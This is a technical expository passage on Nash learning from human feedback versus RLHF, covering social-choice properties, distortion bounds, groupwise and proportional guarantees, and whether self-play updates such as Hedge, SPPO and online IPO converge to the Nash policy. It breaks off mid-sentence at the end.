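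Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that NLHF and maximal lotteries have the same solution if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever answer comes first, the solutions can differ, which is one reason to randomize the order of the answers.

The connection matters because social choice theorists have spent decades working out which properties a collective decision rule can have. One is resistance to clones, which means that adding a clone should not change the outcome. A clone is an option so similar to another that every voter ranks the two side by side. Near-duplicates are common in language model outputs because almost any answer can be phrased in many ways. Suppose two exact copies of A join the three answers, and each pair is equally common in the data. The average win rate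 of B falls to 50%, while that of C rises to 57.5% because C now has three versions of A to beat. The answer with the highest fitted reward would change from B to C, even though C loses to B 80% of the time. Under the Nash policy, the three versions of A split the 50% probability that A had before, and the probabilities of B and C stay the same.

If the same policy is a Nash policy for two groups of people, it is also one for the combined group, because its win rate there is a weighted average of its win rates in the two groups, which are both at least one half. Swamy and colleagues consider this valuable for developers who reuse preference datasets. Citing a 2016 paper by Brandl and colleagues, they add that rules which always choose one option cannot have all such consistency properties at once. However, the guarantee can fail for mixed policies when datasets are merged, because the pooled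 win rates may weight the groups differently from pair to pair. This happens, for example, if one dataset has many comparisons of A with B and the other has many of B with C.

Maximal lotteries also offer a way around Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no deterministic rule for ranking three or more options can avoid a dictator, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options without regard to how people rank the rest (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Brandl and Brandt showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, exactly one rule meets versions of these requirements while treating everyone equally, and its top choice is the maximal lottery.

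Under the independence requirement, adding C doesn't change the group's preference between any two mixtures of A and B, but it can change how often the policy gives each of them. The Nash policy would always give A if C were unavailable, but it gives B with probability one third once C is added.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested some of these properties by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. In one simulated population, three of five voters ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. A majority ranked blue first, but red had the highest average win rate. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, while the one trained with self-play almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue. In another population, with cyclic preferences, self-play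 gave each colour about a third of the time and RLHF settled on green.

The experiment confirms that, in a simple setting, the two objectives produce the results the theory predicts. It used one question with three colours as the allowed answers, and no KL penalty. The self-play method used vote shares calculated directly from the dataset instead of a learned preference model, and a tenth of each training batch was an even sample of the three colours.

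### When no single answer wins

An open-ended prompt has so many possible answers that a Condorcet winner seems unlikely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize the French Revolution. There may be no summary that beats all the others, but there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the Nash policy gives only answers from the Smith set, a property called Smith consistency.

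The Nash policy need not use every answer in the Smith set. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the set contains four answers. The policy gives each of three answers a third of the time and never gives the fourth, although the fourth beats one of the three in two-thirds of comparisons.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether these properties depend on using the win probability as the payoff. They let a player receive $\Psi(t)$ when its answer has probability $t$ of winning. If $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the solution is Smith consistent exactly when

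$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

The first condition makes the game symmetric, and the second makes losing worse than tying. Many payoffs meet both conditions, including the log-odds $\log(t/(1-t))$, which turns the game into ordinary reward maximization when Bradley-Terry holds. Shi and colleagues show that a payoff that depends only on which answer the majority prefers, and so jumps at one half, is also Smith consistent. The table gives the policy that each payoff produces in the A/B/C example and that policy's lowest win rate against any single answer.

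| Payoff | A | B | C | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 50% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Log-odds | 53% | 32% | 15% | 49% |
| Majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% | 43% |

Smith consistency is therefore a fairly weak requirement. It excludes answers outside the top group but leaves the proportions within that group open, and the other two payoffs lose the guarantee of one half. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff that developers could learn from comparisons guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to a chosen target distribution, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. A developer who wanted the model to give each answer in proportion to how many people favour it could not rely on the game for this.

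The condition on payoffs matters in practice because a learned preference model in effect distorts the true preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, the solution is still correct as long as the model identifies the majority in every pair and assigns a probability of 50% when comparing identical answers. Smith consistency also requires antisymmetry, meaning that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee this, including those used by Munos and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues.

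Failure of antisymmetry can greatly change the policy. Suppose three answers form a cycle with 60% majorities, and a fourth is the worst, losing to each of them by 51 to 49. Suppose also that the preference model underrates whichever answer comes first, giving 55% where the true rate is 60%, 35% where it is 40%, and 48.5% where it is 49%. By these figures, the fourth answer never does worse than 48.5%, while each of the others averages only 46.7% against an even mixture of the three. The policy with the best worst case therefore always gives the fourth answer. Running the preference model on both orders and averaging the results restores antisymmetry but doubles the computation. In this example, it also recovers the 60% majorities, so the policy no longer chooses the fourth answer.

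### Should a model randomize its answers?

A user might ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model could answer no (A), yes at a low dose (B), or ask a pharmacist (C). If the judge's preferences follow the A/B/C cycle, the Nash policy answers no half the time, yes at a low dose a third of the time, and refers the user to a pharmacist a sixth of the time. Pásztor and colleagues object that such randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability matter.

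One reply is that factual questions should rarely produce such a cycle. If the judge reliably prefers correct answers to incorrect ones, the Smith set contains only correct answers, and the policy randomizes over wording or detail. Liu and colleagues argue for diverse answers mainly where a prompt asks for opinions rather than facts. Language models also normally sample their answers at random, so users already see some variation. A reward model that gave the three answers nearly equal scores would not settle the medical question either, because RLHF would pick one of them based on small errors in the data.

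These replies work only if the judge can recognize a correct answer. A judge who values caution in one comparison and directness in the next may produce a cycle among answers that give contradictory advice. The judge then prefers no other policy to the Nash policy, which still gives some patients the wrong advice. A developer could always use the most probable answer, but this gives up the guarantee, since a policy that always gives A loses to C 70% of the time. It would be better to treat such a cycle as a sign that the comparisons have not established which answer is correct, and to obtain expert judgements. A mixture is easier to defend when the request is for a poem or a dinner recipe, since several answers can be good and a user may ask more than once.

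### An assistant that faces no rival

A user who asks for help usually reads one answer without comparing it with another. Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that planning for the worst possible opponent makes NLHF inherently more pessimistic than reward-based methods, and doubt that this pessimism always suits a generative model.

The Nash policy can do worse than other policies against a particular opponent. In the A/B/C example, training starts from a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often. A policy that always gives B wins 57% of comparisons against it, while the Nash policy wins exactly 50% because it ties with each answer, so its win rate shows no improvement over the starting model. If the developer knows which alternative matters, such as the model now in use, it makes more sense to maximize the win rate against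 that alternative directly, as IPO does.

One defence of the Nash policy treats the rival as any replacement the developer might consider, whether or not users ever see it. On this reading, a majority would never favour replacing the policy. Swamy and colleagues add that a policy which ties or wins against every alternative never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy, but win rates do not measure how satisfied people are. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, compares the average utility a method achieves with the best achievable average, a test that involves no rival.

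The worst-case guarantee is most useful when a developer does not know what the policy will be compared with, or expects the comparison to change. It is less useful for a single user with a single question.

### Taking turns instead of moving at once

Two proposals from 2026 keep the pairwise preference model but replace the Nash policy with a different solution. Pásztor and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader policy answers first and a Follower policy is given that answer and trained to produce a better one. The Leader is trained to choose answers that do well against the Follower's best response. Without KL penalties, randomizing doesn't help the Leader, because the Follower responds to the actual answer.

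In the A/B/C example, the Leader gives B because its lowest win rate against either alternative is 40%, compared with 30% for A and 20% for C. The fitted reward was also highest for B, but the two rules can give different answers. If A beat B 60% of the time, B beat C 65% and C beat A 75%, the reward would be highest for C, which has the highest average win rate, but the Leader would still give B.

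Because the Leader answers consistently, it lacks the Nash guarantee, and a rival that always gives A beats it 60% of the time. The Follower is meant to make up for this. It answers B with A, A with C, and C with B, so a user who keeps rejecting answers will see all three within three attempts. Pásztor and colleagues argue that this helps when the preferences used in training combine many people's tastes but each user has their own. Without a user to stop it, however, the Follower would cycle through the three answers indefinitely, with the preference model rating each new answer above the last.

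In tests on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently outperformed the RLHF and NLHF baselines, and the Leader performed about as well as the approximate Nash policy. The Follower sees an answer before it writes its own, so its results are stronger evidence about the value of revision than about which solution is better for a single answer.

Koriyama and Liang replace the game with a random process. Start with an answer $x$ from the reference policy, then draw a new answer $y$ with probability proportional to

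$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{U(x,y)},$$

where $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. Repeat the step from the new answer. The probabilities settle down to a fixed distribution, which serves as the trained policy. They settle faster when preferences are closer to what a single score could describe.

With equal reference probabilities and the log-odds as $U$, one step in the A/B/C example gives A, B and C shares of 29%, 42% and 29%. The process eventually settles at 32%, 40% and 28%. This policy gives B far less often than the RLHF policy, which gave it 97% of the time, mostly because the reference policy has more influence at this setting. It is not guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival, and a rival that always gives B beats it in 55% of them.

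Koriyama and Liang also prove that when the part of the preferences that no score can represent is small, their solution and the regularized Nash policy differ from an RLHF solution by the same first-order correction. The first step of their process approximately reproduces that RLHF solution, and the second step already includes most of the correction. When cycles are weak, policy quality therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer one of these pairwise solutions to the other, and the cost and stability of training may matter more.

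## Whose preferences the Nash policy follows when people disagree

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy can reflect a divided population better than a policy that maximizes a reward. Their example has three answers and three types of rater. Each type has a firm preference about one pair of answers and chooses at random within the other pairs. Type 1 is rarer than the other two types by an amount that depends on a small number $\epsilon$, which is 0.1 in the table.

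| Type | Share of raters | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/3 - \epsilon$ = 23% | $y_2$ over $y_1$ |
| 2 | $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ = 38% | $y_1$ over $y_3$ |
| 3 | $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ = 38% | $y_3$ over $y_2$ |

Type 1 always picks $y_2$ over $y_1$ and everyone else does so half the time, so $y_2$ wins 62% of these comparisons. Likewise, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 69% of the time and $y_3$ beats $y_2$ 69% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ 38% of the time each and $y_3$ 23% of the time. A fitted reward is highest for $y_1$, which has the best average win rate, so a policy that only maximizes the reward always outputs $y_1$.

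Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects the diversity of the raters' preferences. They add that the mixture changes smoothly with $\epsilon$, whereas the reward-maximizing policy switches from $y_1$ to $y_2$ as soon as $\epsilon$ falls below zero.

However, the mixture doesn't match the sizes of the rater groups. Type 1 is the smallest group, but its favourite, $y_2$, gets 38%, while $y_3$, the favourite of the larger type 3, gets only 23%. As in any three-way cycle, an answer's share depends on the margin between the other two. The share of $y_3$ therefore equals the proportion of raters who are type 1, the only type with a firm preference between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

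The mixture also pleases fewer people than always giving $y_1$. Under the Nash policy, a randomly chosen user gets their favourite answer 33% of the time and the answer they firmly reject 33% of the time. If the model always gives $y_1$, the figures are 38% and 23%. The Nash policy may still be fairer, because it spreads the disappointment across all three types of user.

The KL penalty also makes the contrast with RLHF smaller. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, RLHF's optimal policy gives $y_1$ 67% of the time, $y_3$ 24% and $y_2$ 9%.

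### A 51–49 split

The example depends on a cycle, and many disagreements don't contain one. If 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives A, and it switches to B if a few people change their minds. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize both RLHF and NLHF for this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. The smoothness that Munos and colleagues describe therefore comes from the cycle in their example and isn't a general property of Nash policies.

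The KL penalty softens the result, but the policy's split between A and B still doesn't track the population's. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the regularized Nash policy gives A 52.5% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and 73% at $\tau = 0.01$. If the reference policy gives A 90% of the time, the regularized policy gives A 91% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. The minority's share depends mostly on the penalty and on how often the model gave each answer before preference training.

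A vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose one can measure how useful an answer is to each person on a scale from 0 to 1. The 51% value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, so they only slightly prefer A. The 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons and the Nash policy always gives it. But the average value of A is 0.31, and that of B is 0.75.

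People may not choose so reliably, though. Someone who barely prefers A might pick B almost as often, while someone who strongly prefers B will nearly always pick it. Suppose people in the majority pick A 61% of the time and people in the minority pick B 99% of the time. Then B wins 68% of comparisons, and the Nash policy always gives B. Inconsistent choices can therefore reveal how strong people's preferences are, and the strongest theoretical result in favour of NLHF depends on this.

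### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a training method can lose because it sees only comparisons. In their model, each user has a hidden utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Shown answers $x$ and $y$, a user with utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ picks $x$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big).$$

Each person thus follows their own Bradley-Terry model, but the population as a whole may not follow one. The temperature parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose and is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. At $\beta = 0$ everyone chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large people almost always pick the answer they value more. The 61% and 99% in the last example correspond to a $\beta$ of about 4.6.

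The trained policy must also stay within a KL budget, a fixed maximum divergence from the reference policy. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility that users get from policy $\pi$. The distortion of a method is the worst case of

$$\frac{\text{highest } U(\pi) \text{ of any policy within the budget}}{U(\text{trained policy})},$$

over all populations, reference policies and budgets, as the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the achievable average.

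Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of NLHF is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which they also write as $(\tfrac12 + o(1))\,\beta$, because the second fraction approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The proof is short. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every policy within the budget, including the one with the highest average utility. Since the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, win rates put limits on average utilities:

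$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\Big(\tfrac14\, U(\pi) - \ell\, U(\pi')\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

The number 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. If $\pi$ is the Nash policy and $\pi'$ is the best policy, the left side is at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times that of the Nash policy. This factor equals the expression above.

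This partly answers Koriyama and Liang's objection that NLHF is too pessimistic. A developer who sees only comparisons cannot tell which permitted policy has the highest average utility, but a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy also does so against that one.

No method can do better if each user supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population in which a minority values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the majority values the special answer at 0 and every other answer slightly above 0. With $\beta = 4.6$, for example, the minority could be 19% of users, and the majority could value the other answers at 0.1. Users then split 50–50 on every pair of answers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others,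 so a method can find it only by luck. If users supply several comparisons each, a method could in principle use the pattern in each person's choices. RLHF and NLHF don't use that pattern, so the same limit still applies to them.

### How much worse reward-based training can be

Without a KL budget, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest average win rate in the data. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of NLHF's if the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently. For large $\beta$, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is about twice NLHF's.

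| $\beta$ | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF, no KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

With a KL budget, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\beta$. The construction that shows this has three answers, A, B and C, and C is far more common in the comparison data than the other two. Suppose $\beta = 4.6$, 95% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and the other 5% value only B, at 1. B beats C in 5.9% of comparisons, while A beats C in only 5.0%, because of the 5% who value only B.

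If C is 100 times as common in the data as each of the others, A and B are rarely compared, so the fitted reward ranks B above A, even though 70% would choose A in a direct comparison. This does harm only when the reference policy splits its answers between A and B and gives C so rarely that the budget cannot make it common. RLHF then moves to B, which has an average utility of 0.05, instead of A, which has 0.21. At $\beta = 10$, a similar construction can give the better answer about 600 times the utility of the one RLHF chooses. NLHF avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between A and B, however rare it is in the data.

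RLHF can do even worse if the two answers in each comparison aren't sampled independently and some pairs are favoured over others. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper bound, whatever the value of $\beta$, while the guarantee for NLHF is unchanged. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

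The exponential result holds only when the comparison data is very unlike the reference policy's answers. Developers avoid that mismatch if they collect comparisons between samples from the reference policy, but may not if they reuse a public dataset. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the data and the reference policy match. Haghtalab also co-authored a later paper, cited in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the worst cases may be a poor guide to typical ones.

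### What the guarantee rests on

The distortion theorem is still the best theoretical argument for NLHF. It requires only that people value answers differently, not that their preferences form cycles, whose frequency among good answers is unknown. It measures benefit to users rather than win rate against another model. It also covers the regularized Nash policy, which developers aim for in practice. That policy achieves the guaranteed fraction of the average utility of any policy that stays at least as close to the reference policy.

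However, the theorem relies on strong assumptions. It treats one prompt at a time and assumes the policy can take any form within the budget, so it does not cover how a neural network generalizes from one prompt to another. It also assumes that training finds the equilibrium. With limited data, the error depends on how often the rarest answer appears. For 1,000 equally common answers and one comparison per user, the bound is uninformative until there are well over a million comparisons on that single prompt.

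The weakest assumption may be that all users choose with the same $\beta$, so that inconsistent choices always indicate a mild preference. Real raters are also inconsistent because they are tired or careless. Suppose 90% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0 but skim the answers and pick A only 52% of the time. The other 10% have the opposite preference and pick B 99% of the time. B then wins 53% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always outputs B, although A has nine times the average utility. If all raters shared a $\beta$ of 4.6, that ratio could never exceed 2.34.

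Ratings of language-model answers contain noise, because people sometimes score the same answer differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, and found 44 cases in which one person scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Some of the apparent disagreement in such data therefore occurs within a single person. The search looked only for gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

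### A good average can hide a badly served group

Suppose 60% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40% have the opposite values. The Nash policy always gives A, which maximizes average utility, so its distortion in this case is exactly 1, but the 40% get nothing. NLHF meets the standard of average utility here, so the fault lies in the standard. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for a diverse population.

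In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose giving different groups different policies. An assistant with user accounts may have access to a person's settings or instructions, so it needn't give everyone the same mixture. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can solve a separate Nash problem for each. Overlapping groups are harder to handle, because a person who is both young and an expert belongs to two groups but can receive only one mixture. Treating every combination of $K$ groups separately could require solving up to $2^K$ training problems, many with little data.

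Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps one mixture of answers and one weight for each group. It answers a user from a weighted blend of the mixtures for the groups they belong to, then uses that user's comparison to update all of those groups. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that NLHF guarantees for the population, measured against the best single mixture for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL budget allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

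Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. The six overlapping groups were the whole sample and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over repeated runs, along with results from a parallel study in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue.

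| Method | Coffee, human ratings | Sky question, model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, and its worst-served group did worse than under no training. This did not happen with the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and the untrained policy gave those answers a third of the time.

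GLHF's gain comes from serving groups differently, since the same algorithm with everyone in one group does little better than NLHF. The gain persists when choices are noisy. At $\beta = 4$, the coffee figures are 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

These experiments are small, and neither study trained a language model. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement, partly after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. GLHF also requires the developer to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each, in training and in use. A more direct test would train NLHF and RLHF models on ratings from people who disagree about language-model answers, as in PRISM, and measure how each group fares.

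### Giving each view its share

When the groups are unknown, a developer might still want each view to appear in proportion to its support. Kim and colleagues define a weak version of this requirement. If a share $w$ of people rank an answer first, the policy must give it with probability at least $\alpha w$, for some positive $\alpha$ that may depend on the population. They prove that NLHF and RLHF, both without a KL penalty, fail this test however small $\alpha$ is. In the 51–49 split, for example, the policy never gives B, even though 49% of people rank it first.

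Picking a person at random and giving their favourite answer would meet the strictest version, with $\alpha = 1$. Developers cannot apply this rule using pairwise probabilities alone, because different populations can produce the same probabilities. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but B is now the favourite of half the raters instead of none.

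Pairwise data do limit the share of people who can rank each answer first. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every alternative, so this share cannot exceed the answer's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues work out which sets of shares fit the comparisons and build a policy from them that passes the weak test. A setting in their method lets the developer move gradually from proportional shares towards always giving the Condorcet winner.

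Shi and colleagues show that changing the game's payoff cannot guarantee exact shares either. Their target, which they call preference matching, is a policy that gives each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's Bradley-Terry score. If people split 51–49 between two answers, the policy would give them 51% and 49% of the time. This conflicts with the usual aim of choosing the Condorcet winner.

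Giving up that aim doesn't solve the problem. The proof covers any payoff that is a fixed constant when both players give the same answer, and otherwise a smooth function of the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities. Shi and colleagues focus on this ratio because it is what can be learned from comparisons. A payoff outside this class can make the target an equilibrium if it gives a player $n - 1$ for matching the opponent's answer and otherwise subtracts the ratio of the opponent's target probability to the player's own. But this requires knowing $n$, the number of possible answers, which is enormous and unknown for a language model.

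The theorem concerns the game without a KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF achieves preference matching if the KL penalty weight is 1 and the reference policy gives every answer equal probability, which no real language model does. Shi and colleagues report that Xiao and colleagues (2024) achieved preference matching with a small change to the RLHF objective. A reward-based method can therefore preserve diversity in this sense, which the game without the penalty cannot do.

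Matching the exact shares of preferences is not always desirable either. A proportional policy would assert a common misconception as often as people believe it, even though they are wrong. Even on matters of taste, it serves the average user less well than always giving the majority's preferred answer. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, always giving A suits 70% of users. A proportional policy gives users their preferred answer only 58% of the time, because it often gives A to people who want B and B to people who want A. A model that knew or asked which answer each user wanted could satisfy everyone.

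## Whether self-play training reaches the Nash policy

The win rate of at least one half and the bound on distortion are properties of the equilibrium, which training has to reach by repeated updates from a reference policy. When preferences form cycles, a policy that keeps shifting towards whichever answer currently does best can circle the equilibrium without ever settling on it. Some published theorems therefore cover only the average of all the policies produced during training, and others apply to training with the KL penalty, which pulls each policy back towards the reference.

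### Why one player is enough

The standard way to solve a two-player game is to let two learners adapt to each other. For language models, this means holding two large models in memory, and training them against each other is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough because the game is symmetric. If both players start with the same policy and follow the same update rule, they have the same win rates, so they make the same updates and remain identical. A developer can therefore train a single policy by comparing its answers with each other.

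The proof that this works relies on a no-regret algorithm, an update rule whose total payoff over $T$ rounds falls short of the best fixed policy's by an amount $\text{Reg}(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. In self-play the policy always plays itself, so it scores exactly one half in every round. For any rival $\pi'$, it follows that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi' \succ \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

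The left side is the rival's win rate against a mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each answer. As training goes on, the largest margin by which any rival can beat this mixture shrinks to zero, but the inequality does not limit how badly the final policy $\pi_T$ might lose. The inequality also requires an antisymmetric preference model, since otherwise a policy might not score one half against itself.

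For language models, the usual no-regret algorithm is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. Its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t | x)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P(y \succ \pi_t|x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a fresh answer from the current policy. In SPO, the method of Swamy and colleagues, an answer's reward is this win rate, which the developer estimates from sampled answers and passes to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

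### Thirty-five updates on three answers

We can calculate the updates exactly in the A/B/C example, where the Nash policy gives the answers 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Suppose the policy starts by giving each answer equally often and $\eta = 2$. The second-to-last column of the table shows how often the current policy would lose to its best rival, and the last column shows the same for the average of all policies so far.

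| Updates | A | B | C | Best rival against current policy | Best rival against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 29% | 55% | 17% | 52% | 55% |
| 10 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 54% | 52% |
| 15 | 58% | 38% | 3% | 53% | 52% |
| 20 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 58% | 52% |
| 25 | 75% | 13% | 13% | 61% | 52% |
| 30 | 55% | 11% | 34% | 58% | 51% |
| 35 | 26% | 26% | 49% | 62% | 51% |

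B does best against the even mixture, so it rises first. Once B is common, A gains because it beats B, and then C gains because it beats A. After 35 updates, the policy has circled the equilibrium once and is further from it than at the start. The average of the policies is 51% A, 32% B and 18% C, close to the Nash policy.

Bad luck with the starting point is not the cause. When the Nash policy $\pi^*$ uses every answer, as it does here, each update changes its divergence from the current policy by

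$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\frac12\right)}.$$

The exponents average zero because the policy ties with itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the right side is never negative. Every update therefore moves the policy farther from equilibrium, unless the policy is already there. In the example, the divergence grows from 0.09 to 0.24 over the 35 updates. Smaller steps slow this drift but cannot reverse it.

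A developer who stopped self-play after 35 updates would have a policy that loses 62% of comparisons to a rival that always gives B. The RLHF policy in the same example, which gives B 97% of the time, loses at most 59% to any rival. The game's standard is how often a policy loses to its strongest rival, so self-play stopped at the wrong time can do worse than the RLHF it was meant to replace.

The final policy behaves much better when the preferences contain no cycle. Swamy and colleagues prove that if one option beats all the others by a clear enough margin, the average policy's error shrinks at about $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. If A and B are the only answers and A beats B 60% of the time, A's win rate against any mixture of the two is ten points higher than B's. With $\eta = 2$, A's probability reaches 99% after 23 updates and stays above that.

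Self-play also eventually corrects the error that the flawed copy caused in the reward model. In that example, the formal answer A narrowly beats the informal answer B, and B has a flawed copy, C. When training starts from equal shares with $\eta = 2$, B gains at first because it beats C so easily. After three updates the policy gives B 52% of the time and A 40%, so a developer who stopped there would repeat the reward model's mistake. As C disappears, it affects the win rates less, and A overtakes B at the seventh update. A reaches 99% after a little over 50 updates.

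### Fitting the update with a neural network

A language model does not store a probability for each answer that a developer can simply multiply. Training has to change the network's weights so that the probabilities move in roughly the right way. Wu and colleagues start by taking logarithms of the Hedge update:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = \eta\, P(y\succ\pi_t|x) - \log Z_t(x),$$

where $Z_t$ is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Their method, SPPO, treats this equation as a regression problem. In each round the policy generates $K$ answers to every prompt, and the preference model compares them to estimate each answer's win rate $\hat P$. The developer chooses which answers to keep and trains the next policy to minimize

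$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t|x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. With $\eta = 2$, an answer that wins 70% of them should become about 1.5 times as likely.

The loss uses $\eta/2$ in place of $\log Z_t$, which takes a lot of compute to estimate. The true value is never smaller than $\eta/2$, by the same inequality that explains the outward drift, so the loss's target probabilities add up to slightly more than 1. At the first update in the A/B/C example they add up to 1.005, which is a negligible error, but the error grows with the step size. Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided the network can represent each exact update. Their proof uses the true $Z_t$, but their experiments used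 the simplified loss.

Other methods fit the difference between two answers, which cancels $Z_t$. Wu and colleagues object that such a loss controls only the gap between winner and loser. For example, IPO's loss is zero if the winner's log-probability falls by 1 and the loser's by 2, in units of the step size, even though both answers have become less likely. SPPO's targets are a rise of one half for the winner and a fall of one half for the loser.

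Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, is one of the methods that fit differences. Its theory uses the gap between two answers' win rates, but according to Wu and colleagues, its practical version repeats ordinary DPO on new data in each round. They add that the experiments mixed GPT-4's answers into the training data and built the preference pairs from numerical scores that GPT-4 gave each answer. Pairs built from scores cannot form a cycle, so the experiments can test repeated DPO with a strong judge, but not how it handles cyclic preferences.

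Online IPO applies the IPO loss to fresh pairs from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that this makes IPO train toward an equilibrium instead of against a fixed opponent. Their variant IPO-MD draws the pairs from a mixture of the current and reference policies. The Tencent team's closely related Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) also fits log-probability differences with a squared loss, and it includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

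### Nash-MD and the regularized game

The KL penalty changes both the target and the path towards it. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

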